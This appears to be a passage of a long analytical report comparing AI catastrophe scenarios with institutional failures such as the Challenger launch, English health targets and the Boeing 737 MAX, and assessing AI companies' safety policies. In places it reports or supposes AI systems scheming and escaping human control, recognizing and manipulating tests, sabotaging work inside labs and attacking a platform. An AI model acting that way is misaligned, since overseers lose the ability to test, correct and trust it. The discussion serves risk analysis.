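# Which AI Catastrophe Scenarios Repeat Known Institutional Failures

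## What institutional failure is and how to test an AI scenario against it

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over society. Some resemble past industrial accidents and bureaucratic failures, in which people relax safety rules to meet deadlines, no one is responsible for a decision, or a target displaces the purpose it was meant to serve. Others involve a problem organizations have little experience with, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by taking actions with software tools) that works against the people trying to correct it. Decades of accident inquiries, audits and regulation can help with scenarios that repeat an old kind of failure, but those remedies may not address scenarios that don't.

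A threat model describes how AI development or use could cause a catastrophe, including who does what, what follows, and at what point harm occurs. An institutional failure mode is a recurring way in which organizations cause harm that no member intended. The failure modes that matter most here are procedural drift, responsibility diffusion and metric fixation, all of which researchers identified in cases unrelated to AI.

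### Procedural drift: the Challenger launch

Procedural drift is the gradual movement of actual practice away from the written safety rule. Its best-known form is the "normalization of deviance," which the sociologist Diane Vaughan identified from the records of the American space shuttle program. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes it as people coming to treat a practice that breaks safety norms as normal because they keep doing it and no disaster follows.

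The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The fault was in a joint of a solid rocket booster, where two rubber O-rings had to keep hot gas in. The second ring was a backup for the first. The joint was originally designed so that hot gas would never touch either ring.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 pressure test showed the two halves of the joint bending apart under load, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, did not expect this to cause serious problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did, and in a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable." NASA kept the design. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to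 a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring stopped working as a backup once pressure built up and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, but NASA continued to fly the shuttle.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the flights continued. The first decision set a precedent. Engineers examined the damage and judged that the joint could withstand that much, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely. They then treated erosion within the range they had already seen as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. When a flight came back with worse damage, they widened the range. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle,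 compares this expanding range of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. A clean flight often followed a damaged one, so engineers thought their latest fix had worked. Other warnings looked like flukes. Before a January 1985 launch, the shuttle stood through three nights of unprecedented cold. Engineers found after the flight that gas had eroded the first ring and reached the second. They knew they needed data on how cold affected O-rings, but such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the work remained a low priority. Later that year Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint because of ring damage and then waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission found that neither the NASA official who chaired the top-level review nor the shuttle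 program manager knew of the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida pad might fall to 18°F overnight. At 8:45 that evening, 34 people in three places joined a telephone conference. The Presidential Commission was somewhat surprised that no one had thought to invite a safety representative. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, a figure they took from earlier flights. Mulloy of NASA replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

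The case is important because managers then reversed the usual burden of proof. A contractor ordinarily had to show that its hardware was safe to fly, but that night managers asked the engineers to show that it was unsafe. The engineers couldn't, because nobody had produced good data on how cold affected the O-rings. The earlier judgment that erosion was acceptable had kept money and time away from tests that might have overturned it. "I had no data to quantify it," the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said of his own argument. Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Its managers voted without the engineers, and the company came back with a recommendation to launch. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, no one spoke. It was 36°F at liftoff the next morning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

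The Presidential Commission blamed a flawed decision process and thought that the people in charge would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she had expected a typical case of misconduct, but that the documents in the National Archives showed people consistently following their own procedures. By her account, everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but they did not share a sense of how serious it was, because senior officials depended on the project engineers' own analysis and had no separate way to check it. She calls this structural secrecy, to distinguish it from managers hiding bad news.

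These accounts conflict less on the facts than they first appear to, since an official can know that rings erode and never hear of six waivers. But they point to different repairs. The Commission's account supports better reporting and different managers, and NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible. Vaughan expects new managers under the same budget and schedule to drift again. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, under other managers and after years of accepting strikes by loose foam, is good evidence for her account. The chapter of the Columbia report that draws the parallel is not independent support, because Vaughan's CV lists her as its author. The Commission's documentary history, which she did not write, is a better check, and it also records that NASA and Thiokol responded to ring damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

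### Responsibility diffusion: many hands and bystanders

Responsibility diffusion occurs when a decision is divided among so many people or units that no one is accountable for the outcome. For example, every responsible party signed a statement of readiness before each shuttle flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this consensus by signature in effect left no one accountable.

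Its moral side is known as "the problem of many hands," which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many different ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy, or the organization as a whole. Thompson argues that both habits distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask of each person whether their act or omission helped to cause the result, and whether they acted freely, without compulsion or excusable ignorance.

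Mulloy's waivers clearly meet the causal half of that test. The other half is harder to establish, because he and his colleagues believed that the joint had ample margin, and their organization had spent years giving them reasons to believe it. Normalized deviance and the problem of many hands therefore reinforce each other, since the gradual drift gives everyone involved an honest excuse.

Not all philosophers accept that real gaps in responsibility exist. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that people declare such gaps too quickly, mostly for methodological reasons. They may well be right, but a practical problem would remain. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that the involvement of many people makes failures harder to investigate and correct. Investigators who cannot establish who made a decision will have trouble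 working out what to change.

Psychology offers a cleaner demonstration that being in a group can, by itself, keep people from acting. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) starts from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times had reported that 38 neighbors watched without helping, and commentators blamed apathy. Darley and Latané suspected that the presence of other witnesses had changed how each one acted, and they built an experiment to isolate that effect.

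A student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recorded voices that she believed were other students. One of them had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The intercom carried only his voice during his turn, so she could not find out what the others were doing. The researchers timed how long she took to leave the room and report the seizure. In the main comparison, they varied only how many other people she thought were listening.

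Eighty-five percent of the students who believed they were the only witness reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out. The figure was 62 percent with one other supposed witness and 31 percent with four others. Average response times across the three groups rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Personality scores, including measures of alienation and social responsibility, did not predict who would help. Many of the students who did not report it had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

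More witnesses also means more people who might help the victim. If each of n witnesses helps with probability P, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For each of the three percentages, this formula gives about 85 percent, so by the end of the seizure the victim was about as likely to get help from a larger group as from a lone witness. At 45 seconds, however, a lone witness had helped about half the time, while the victim's chance of help from five witnesses was zero. Diffusion delayed help here, and how much such a delay matters depends on how quickly the victim needs help.

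The groups were small (13 students in two of the conditions, 26 in the other), and the situation was artificial in one important way, since the students could not talk to each other. The 34 people on the Challenger call could, but rank and a lack of quantitative data still kept some of them quiet. So the experiment isolates the effect of each person feeling less responsible for acting, while in organizations hierarchy and division of labor also diffuse responsibility.

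### Metric fixation: the English health targets

Metric fixation is the pursuit of a measured target at the expense of the purpose behind it. One of two laws that describe it is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who studied why the British government failed to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ..." People change what they do when they know their numbers will be used to control them, so the numbers no longer measure what they used to.

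Campbell's law, formulated by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, says that the more decision makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. When schools are judged by test scores, Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will stop being a reliable measure of school quality, and Campbell's law adds that the schools themselves will get worse.

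Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined what happened when the English National Health Service was managed by targets, a system they call "targets and terror." From 2001 the health department gave each hospital and ambulance trust a public star rating that summarized its performance on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor scores were at higher risk of being fired and publicly shamed.

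The published numbers improved quickly. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. None of those three countries used star ratings, so they serve as a rough control group.

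Ambulance trusts and hospitals also gamed their targets. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. Graphs of such records showed a strange spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In the worst case, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision, and that is probably an undercount.

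It is unclear how much of the improvement was real, because much of the data came from the rated organizations themselves and nobody audited it systematically. In 2004–05 the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey remembered being seen that quickly. Still, the survey figure had been 69 percent two years before, so patients seem to have noticed some gain. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the approach brought waiting times down. Gaming and real improvement can coexist. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations gamed the numbers, so most did not. Metric fixation is hard to catch because the measured thing often does get better while damage builds up where nobody is measuring. Some staff certainly falsified records on purpose,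 but nobody intended to blind anyone.

### The four questions

Resemblances between AI scenarios and old disasters are easy to find, but a resemblance in one respect can hide a large difference in another. The following four questions therefore examine separate parts of the comparison, and their answers can differ. They are a working test made for this report, separate from the existing classifications of AI risk, and someone else could reasonably divide the comparison differently.

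1. **Precedent for the cause.** Has every causal step happened in organizations without AI?
2. **Precedent for the outcome.** Has an outcome of that scale and permanence happened?
3. **Working correctives.** Do the correctives that ended earlier cases still operate?
4. **No resisting agent.** Is the system free of an agent that resists correction?

A corrective is anything that has stopped or repaired an institutional failure, such as refusal, leaks, outside opposition, or investigation and reform. A scenario is continuous with known institutional failures if the answer to all four questions is yes, and partly continuous if the answer to only some of them is yes.

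For Challenger, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, and the pattern is not unique to NASA. Barkett and colleagues find similar habits behind the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example. The second question is just as easy to answer. The loss of seven people and a spacecraft was terrible, but accidents of that size had happened before, and NASA survived it. The shuttle program flew another 87 missions before it lost Columbia.

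The third question takes more care. Correctives inside NASA failed when the engineers objected and then gave way, but outside correctives partly worked. A presidential commission took testimony and published it, and NASA reviewed its whole list of critical parts, let engineers into every level of the readiness reviews and set up a new safety office. Much of this later eroded. Vaughan points out that the new office never got the direct authority the commission had asked for, that safety staff still drew their funds from the activities they oversaw, and that later budget cuts reduced their numbers again. After Columbia, Graham Warwick reported that investigators had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. So the answer for Challenger is yes, although the repair decayed and had to be done again.

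Challenger passes the fourth question only if "resists correction" is read in a fairly strong sense. People in organizations resist correction constantly, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that its own recommendations would be "internally resisted." But people who resist in this way argue in meetings, leave records, lose arguments and eventually retire, and Vaughan could later read their documents in a public archive. Their resistance belongs under the third question, as one reason why correctives work badly. The fourth question is about an agent with its own goals that notices attempts to correct it and adapts to defeat them. Nothing at NASA did this, and inspectors could see the O-ring erosion.

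Humans can be agents of this kind. Bevan and Hood mention Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and who apparently could stop when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion. His killings would not have lowered a star rating. So a danger can have a human precedent even when the answer to the fourth question is no. That answer means better structures and incentives may not be enough, because something inside the system will be looking for a way around them.

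### Why a familiar cause can have an unfamiliar outcome

Calling a catastrophe "just an institutional failure" shouldn't reassure anyone, though many people hear it that way. Knowing the cause tells us little about how far the harm will spread, which depends mostly on what the organization controls. The same slide in standards that killed seven astronauts could kill far more people in a system that more people depend on.

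Whether a society can recover from a failure is a separate question, and it depends on who is left to correct it. Challenger's loss was sudden, public and confined to one vehicle, and Congress, the press and the engineers who had objected were all still there afterwards. The harm at the English eye clinic was slower and less visible, and it came to light through incident forms that staff had kept for all patients. An equally ordinary failure can become permanent if there are no outside bodies, no records or no time to correct it. In some AI scenarios, competition and convenience are enough to remove these safeguards.

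Organizations have drifted, gamed metrics and avoided responsibility for as long as they have existed, and civilization has survived. This is some evidence that it will survive similar failures involving AI. But past survival is much less informative when the stakes have grown than when the next case resembles the earlier ones. NASA also relied too heavily on past success when it counted each safe return as proof that the O-rings had a safety margin.

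A new kind of cause can also have a small effect. If developers catch a model misbehaving in an evaluation, the result may be no worse than a week of disrupted work. The test therefore has separate questions for cause and outcome.

The main scenarios to sort are these:

- **Organizational accident:** an AI developer's safety practice slides from one release to the next until a system does enormous harm that nobody there intended.
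- **Bad metrics and scattered responsibility at scale:** companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems that chase measurable targets, and no person owns the results.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, until people permanently lose their influence over all three.
- **Takeover by misaligned agents:** AI models pursue ends that their developers or users did not intend, conceal those ends ("scheming"), and escape human control.
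- **Catastrophic misuse:** people deliberately use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction or to cripple critical infrastructure.
- **AI-enabled seizure of power:** a small group uses AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

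## The view that AI catastrophe would be an organizational accident

On one view, the cause of an AI catastrophe would lie inside the companies that build and run AI systems. An AI developer could cause a disaster much as NASA lost Challenger, with competent people following procedures while the standards behind them slip. Nobody has to intend the harm, and the AI does not need goals of its own. Barkett and colleagues, who make the most direct case for this view, argue that a company can complete all its own safety checks and still drift toward catastrophe, because the drift happens in how people carry out and interpret the checks.

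### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues look in AI companies for four mechanisms identified by research on past accidents. The most obvious is production pressure. A few companies compete to release the best model, and the American and Chinese governments treat AI leadership as a matter of national security. Under this pressure, a safety test that could delay a release starts to look like an obstacle. Anyone who wants to wait has to make the case for delay, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before the Challenger launch.

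False assurance from past success is harder for staff to notice. A model passes its tests, the company releases it, nothing terrible happens, and people come to trust both the model and the tests a little more. They bring that extra trust to the next model, which is more capable. But past success doesn't rule out hidden weaknesses. The Go-playing program KataGo played better than any human, and then researchers found an odd strategy that let amateurs beat it consistently. Its earlier games hadn't exposed the weakness because ordinary opponents didn't play that way.

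Structural secrecy comes from the division of labor. Safety researchers, product teams and executives see different information and have different incentives, so a worrying result can be documented without anyone in authority acting on it. Barkett and colleagues point to researchers who have left AI companies and said publicly that the companies put products before safety.

They consider weak outside oversight perhaps the furthest along of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run their own tests and decide whether the results permit a release. Few outsiders can check this work, because people mostly learn to evaluate the most advanced models by building them. Outside oversight is weak, but their word for this, "erosion," fits AI poorly because that oversight started from almost nothing and has grown. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining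 how its practices meet California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI companies are worse placed than their predecessors. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI companies are at most a little over a decade old and face all four mechanisms at once. They cite a review of 33 studies, which found normalized deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. Their evidence about AI companies is thinner, mostly published policies, public resignations and other research, with nothing like the internal NASA documents that Vaughan read. They say this evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it.

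### The Boeing 737 MAX

For people who hold this view, the Boeing 737 MAX is the best example of a company certifying its own work. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it in time.

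According to Barkett and colleagues, the trouble began when Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo. Boeing could design a new airplane or put larger engines on the existing 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and if regulators accepted it as a variant of the existing plane, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. But the larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

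Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only on the rare occasions when the nose pitched steeply upward. During development, engineers gave it more authority over the plane and let it rely on one sensor, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. They judged each change acceptable when they made it, as with the O-rings, where each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might have caught this, but it had authorized Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and they did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to rely on that record instead of checking independently. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

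An AI company that evaluates its own model has even more freedom than Boeing had, because Boeing's employees applied standards that a regulator had written, while an AI company has largely written its own. Boeing is an awkward example of normalized deviance, however, because according to Barkett and colleagues, its engineers knew the risks and commercial pressure overrode them. At NASA, people sincerely believed that the joint had margin to spare. Knowingly accepting a risk is a different failure from gradually ceasing to see it, and the difference matters for AI companies too.

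### What three disasters can and cannot show

Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX all ended badly, which limits what anyone can learn from them. If nine in ten organizations running hazardous technology drifted in this way, there would be about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of finding drift in all three cases even if it contributed to none of the disasters. The review of 33 studies makes this problem worse in a way, because the more common drift is, the less it helps identify organizations heading for a disaster.

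Barkett and colleagues accept much of this objection. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. The objection therefore rules out using these histories to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, but it does not undermine the causal explanation of each case. Investigators could trace the O-ring decision from flight to flight, for example, and see how past success changed what engineers accepted.

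### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected some accidents of this kind however well people behaved. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to stop or repair anything. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up in one department rarely ruins the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can usually foresee how it might fail.

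At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a maintenance tag hid the indicator lights for a different valve. The instruments seemed to contradict each other, and the operators misunderstood the reactor's condition and acted on that mistake. They had trained for the anomalies they expected, but not for that combination. Perrow argued that extra safety devices do not reliably solve the problem, because each one adds new interactions. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

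A group of researchers centered at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had far fewer accidents than his theory seemed to allow, and called them high-reliability organizations. People in these organizations are preoccupied with failure and report near misses and small errors. In an emergency, whoever knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank. Perrow's side replied that no drill prepares people for an interaction nobody has imagined. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against close calls with American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fit better.

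AI agents plausibly have both of Perrow's properties. They act through many software tools at machine speed, and their developers can't fully explain why a model does what it does. Coupling is probably easier to change. OpenAI announced safeguards in November 2026 that would loosen it, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company trains its models offline, halts the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The high-reliability approach is harder to copy because carrier crews become reliable by repeating the same operations with familiar equipment, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

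Organizational accidents can also happen without competition. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor without commercial rivals. In April 1979, procedural failure and poor maintenance at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. A harmless accident of this type has already happened in AI. While tidying up code, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used in training, so the model learned to produce the worst text it could. The training continued overnight because nobody stopped it. A slower AI race would reduce the pressure on companies, but a company that wasn't rushed could still make that mistake, so it would still need staff who look for flaws and managers who want to hear about them.

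### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also see the danger in organizations, but are much more hopeful about how organizations will handle AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the world, but people and institutions stayed in charge of them and had time to adapt.

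They first argue that AI spreads slowly, because a new method has little effect until someone builds a product with it, people adopt the product and organizations rearrange themselves around it. Electric power took almost 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories first had to change their layout. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

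Narayanan and Kapoor then separate capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A capable system can do great harm only if it gets power, and organizations decide how much to give it. They can audit and monitor a system, limit its access to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

For the same reason, they argue that safety depends on how people deploy a model, not only on the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from a scam. Refusing such requests would block honest users, so the main defenses have to be elsewhere, in email filters and secure browsers. They apply the same reasoning to misalignment. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before they trusted it with anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative,"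 meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor count on organizations to demand a record of reliable performance before they trust a system with more. Barkett and colleagues would object that NASA had such a record for the O-rings, and the record misled it. Self-driving car companies do provide some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Waymo was careful and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. But a crash on a public street is easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies, whose harms are much harder to trace, got away with more.

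Other critics reject the comparison with electricity altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is little guide to the technology they are adopting. Earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI can do some of the thinking and acting itself. The essay also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be more intelligent in any useful sense than people who use AI, because that definition credits every improvement in AI to the humans. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov long maintained that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

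Narayanan and Kapoor reply to another critic, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that even self-improving AI would face limits outside its own design, such as laws, slow-moving organizations and the need for real-world experiments. They add that their claims about the economy and about safety rest on different arguments, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other.

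That is probably the right way to read them, and they may well be correct that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly. But the organizations best placed to cause an AI accident are the AI companies, which adopt their own models almost immediately. The 2026 essay reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 percent of its own code. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risk, Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by AI to be greatest inside major AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained and tested. The OpenAI models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 were still being evaluated at the time, so slow adoption elsewhere would not have helped.

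### Do safety policies follow the evidence or the competition?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. If a company is learning, its safety policy should change when new safety information arrives, and its danger thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, the policy should change in response to competitors, its language should become more permissive, and clauses that allow adjustments for competition should become entrenched. They have not run this test. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly revised their policies often enough to allow a rough test, although a company's stated reason for a revision may not be its real one.

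#### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

On balance, the October 2024 revision looks more like learning than a repeat of the O-ring story, although a company that misses a rule and then relaxes it deserves some suspicion. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer that Anthropic's testers had not been able to measure, and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) discloses these lapses and gives technical reasons for the changes,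 mainly that frequent deadlines produced rushed tests. It does not mention a competitor in its account of the revision.

A small change that Anthropic made in May 2025 to its security standard for more dangerous models is more worrying. The standard had excluded only one kind of insider threat, highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

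The February 2026 rewrite is the clearest case of a policy changing in response to competitors. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, though it admits that this situation "has not yet arisen." Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An appendix now sets out how Anthropic's actions will depend on its rivals. For example, it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, but only until it no longer believes it has one. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

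The rewrite can be read benignly, as the result of more than two years of learning what had worked, which is how Anthropic (2026) presented it. The new policy requires published safety goals and detailed public risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of those goals, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

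The competitive explanation is still the more convincing one for the pause commitment, because it is the one Anthropic gives. Anthropic wrote down which protections it thinks the industry needs and explained why it would not promise to meet them alone. It made that choice knowingly and under pressure, which is closer to Boeing's case as Barkett and colleagues describe it than to the normalization of deviance Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers came to believe that the joint was safe. Training staff to notice drift would therefore do little to prevent such a choice.

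In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). We would not expect this from drift. The company said that no incident had prompted the decision, and it began moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, connects steps like these to what he calls a "Race to the Top." He argues that a leading company can push its rivals toward safer practices by example, since recruits and customers will ask for the same elsewhere.

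The delay is evidence against simple drift, but it is only one decision. It was also not very costly on the day, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the written policy as current on December 2, so the company remains free to decide differently next time.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed a similar course. Under the 2023 version, the company would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The clause about rivals is the kind of change one would expect from drift.

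OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead describes the revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing risk and focusing on the dangers that matter most. An outside reviewer partly agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finding that the new version was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and treated misaligned models inside the company more seriously. But the reviewer did not think it was much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

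The changes in 2026 have followed safety information more closely. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after the Hugging Face attack and after its next model, Astra, came close to the critical level for hacking ability. It also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September the company concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and required stronger safeguards for its release, according to its *Path to Astra*. A skeptic could reply that OpenAI once refused to release anything above "medium." That 2023 limit is not exactly comparable, because it applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the newer levels describe what a model can do.

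OpenAI's reorganization of its Preparedness team is harder to judge. In 2023, OpenAI gave this team the technical work behind the framework, including regular reports to an internal safety advisory group. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denies this and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one area of risk.

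OpenAI's latest reorganization may have left no single team with all the relevant information, a worrying possibility that would resemble the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA. It is the company's third such reorganization, after it dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and it came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

The arrangement could also work better than the old one. A central risk team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, and analysts who sit with the engineers may learn about problems sooner. OpenAI did slow down Astra in August, after the reorganization, so someone there could still delay a model. If these leaders answer to the head of safety and not to the people who ship products, the parallel with NASA is weaker than it looks. The test is whether any of them can stop a release that the rest of the company wants.

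Across both companies, the largest concessions to competition came in 2025 and early 2026. Most of the tightening of rules came later in 2026, some of it after a serious incident. This would be encouraging if it lasted, but NASA also tightened its rules after Challenger, and those improvements eroded over the following years.

### Companies that know the history, and systems that are hard to inspect

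AI companies have an advantage that NASA and Boeing lacked. They employ people who have read about these disasters, and some of the companies publish more about the dangers of their products than their critics do. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this but do not think awareness is enough while the underlying pressures remain. NASA's history supports them, since the agency lost Columbia seven years after Vaughan published her 1996 book on Challenger.

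Still, awareness of these problems has produced rules to address them. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the official in charge of the policy. It also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. NASA's engineers could have benefited from similar protections. But in July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 people, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. The change may be sensible for security, but it leaves fewer people in a position to object.

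The difficulty of inspecting AI is a more serious problem for the analogy. Engineers could take an O-ring out of a returned booster and measure the damage, but there is no equivalent measurement for most of what worries people about AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the decision depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Boisjoly also had to rely on judgment during the Challenger call. Anthropic responded better than NASA did, since it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

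Barkett and colleagues think poor visibility makes their argument stronger, because people cannot correct what they can't see. They are right about systems that are merely complicated, such as the reactor at Three Mile Island. But Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing." A space shuttle O-ring eroded the same way whether or not anyone planned to inspect it. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, even a careful company with honest managers and plenty of time could approve it, and the organization would not be the only cause of a resulting accident.

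## The view that AI would scale up bad metrics and scattered responsibility

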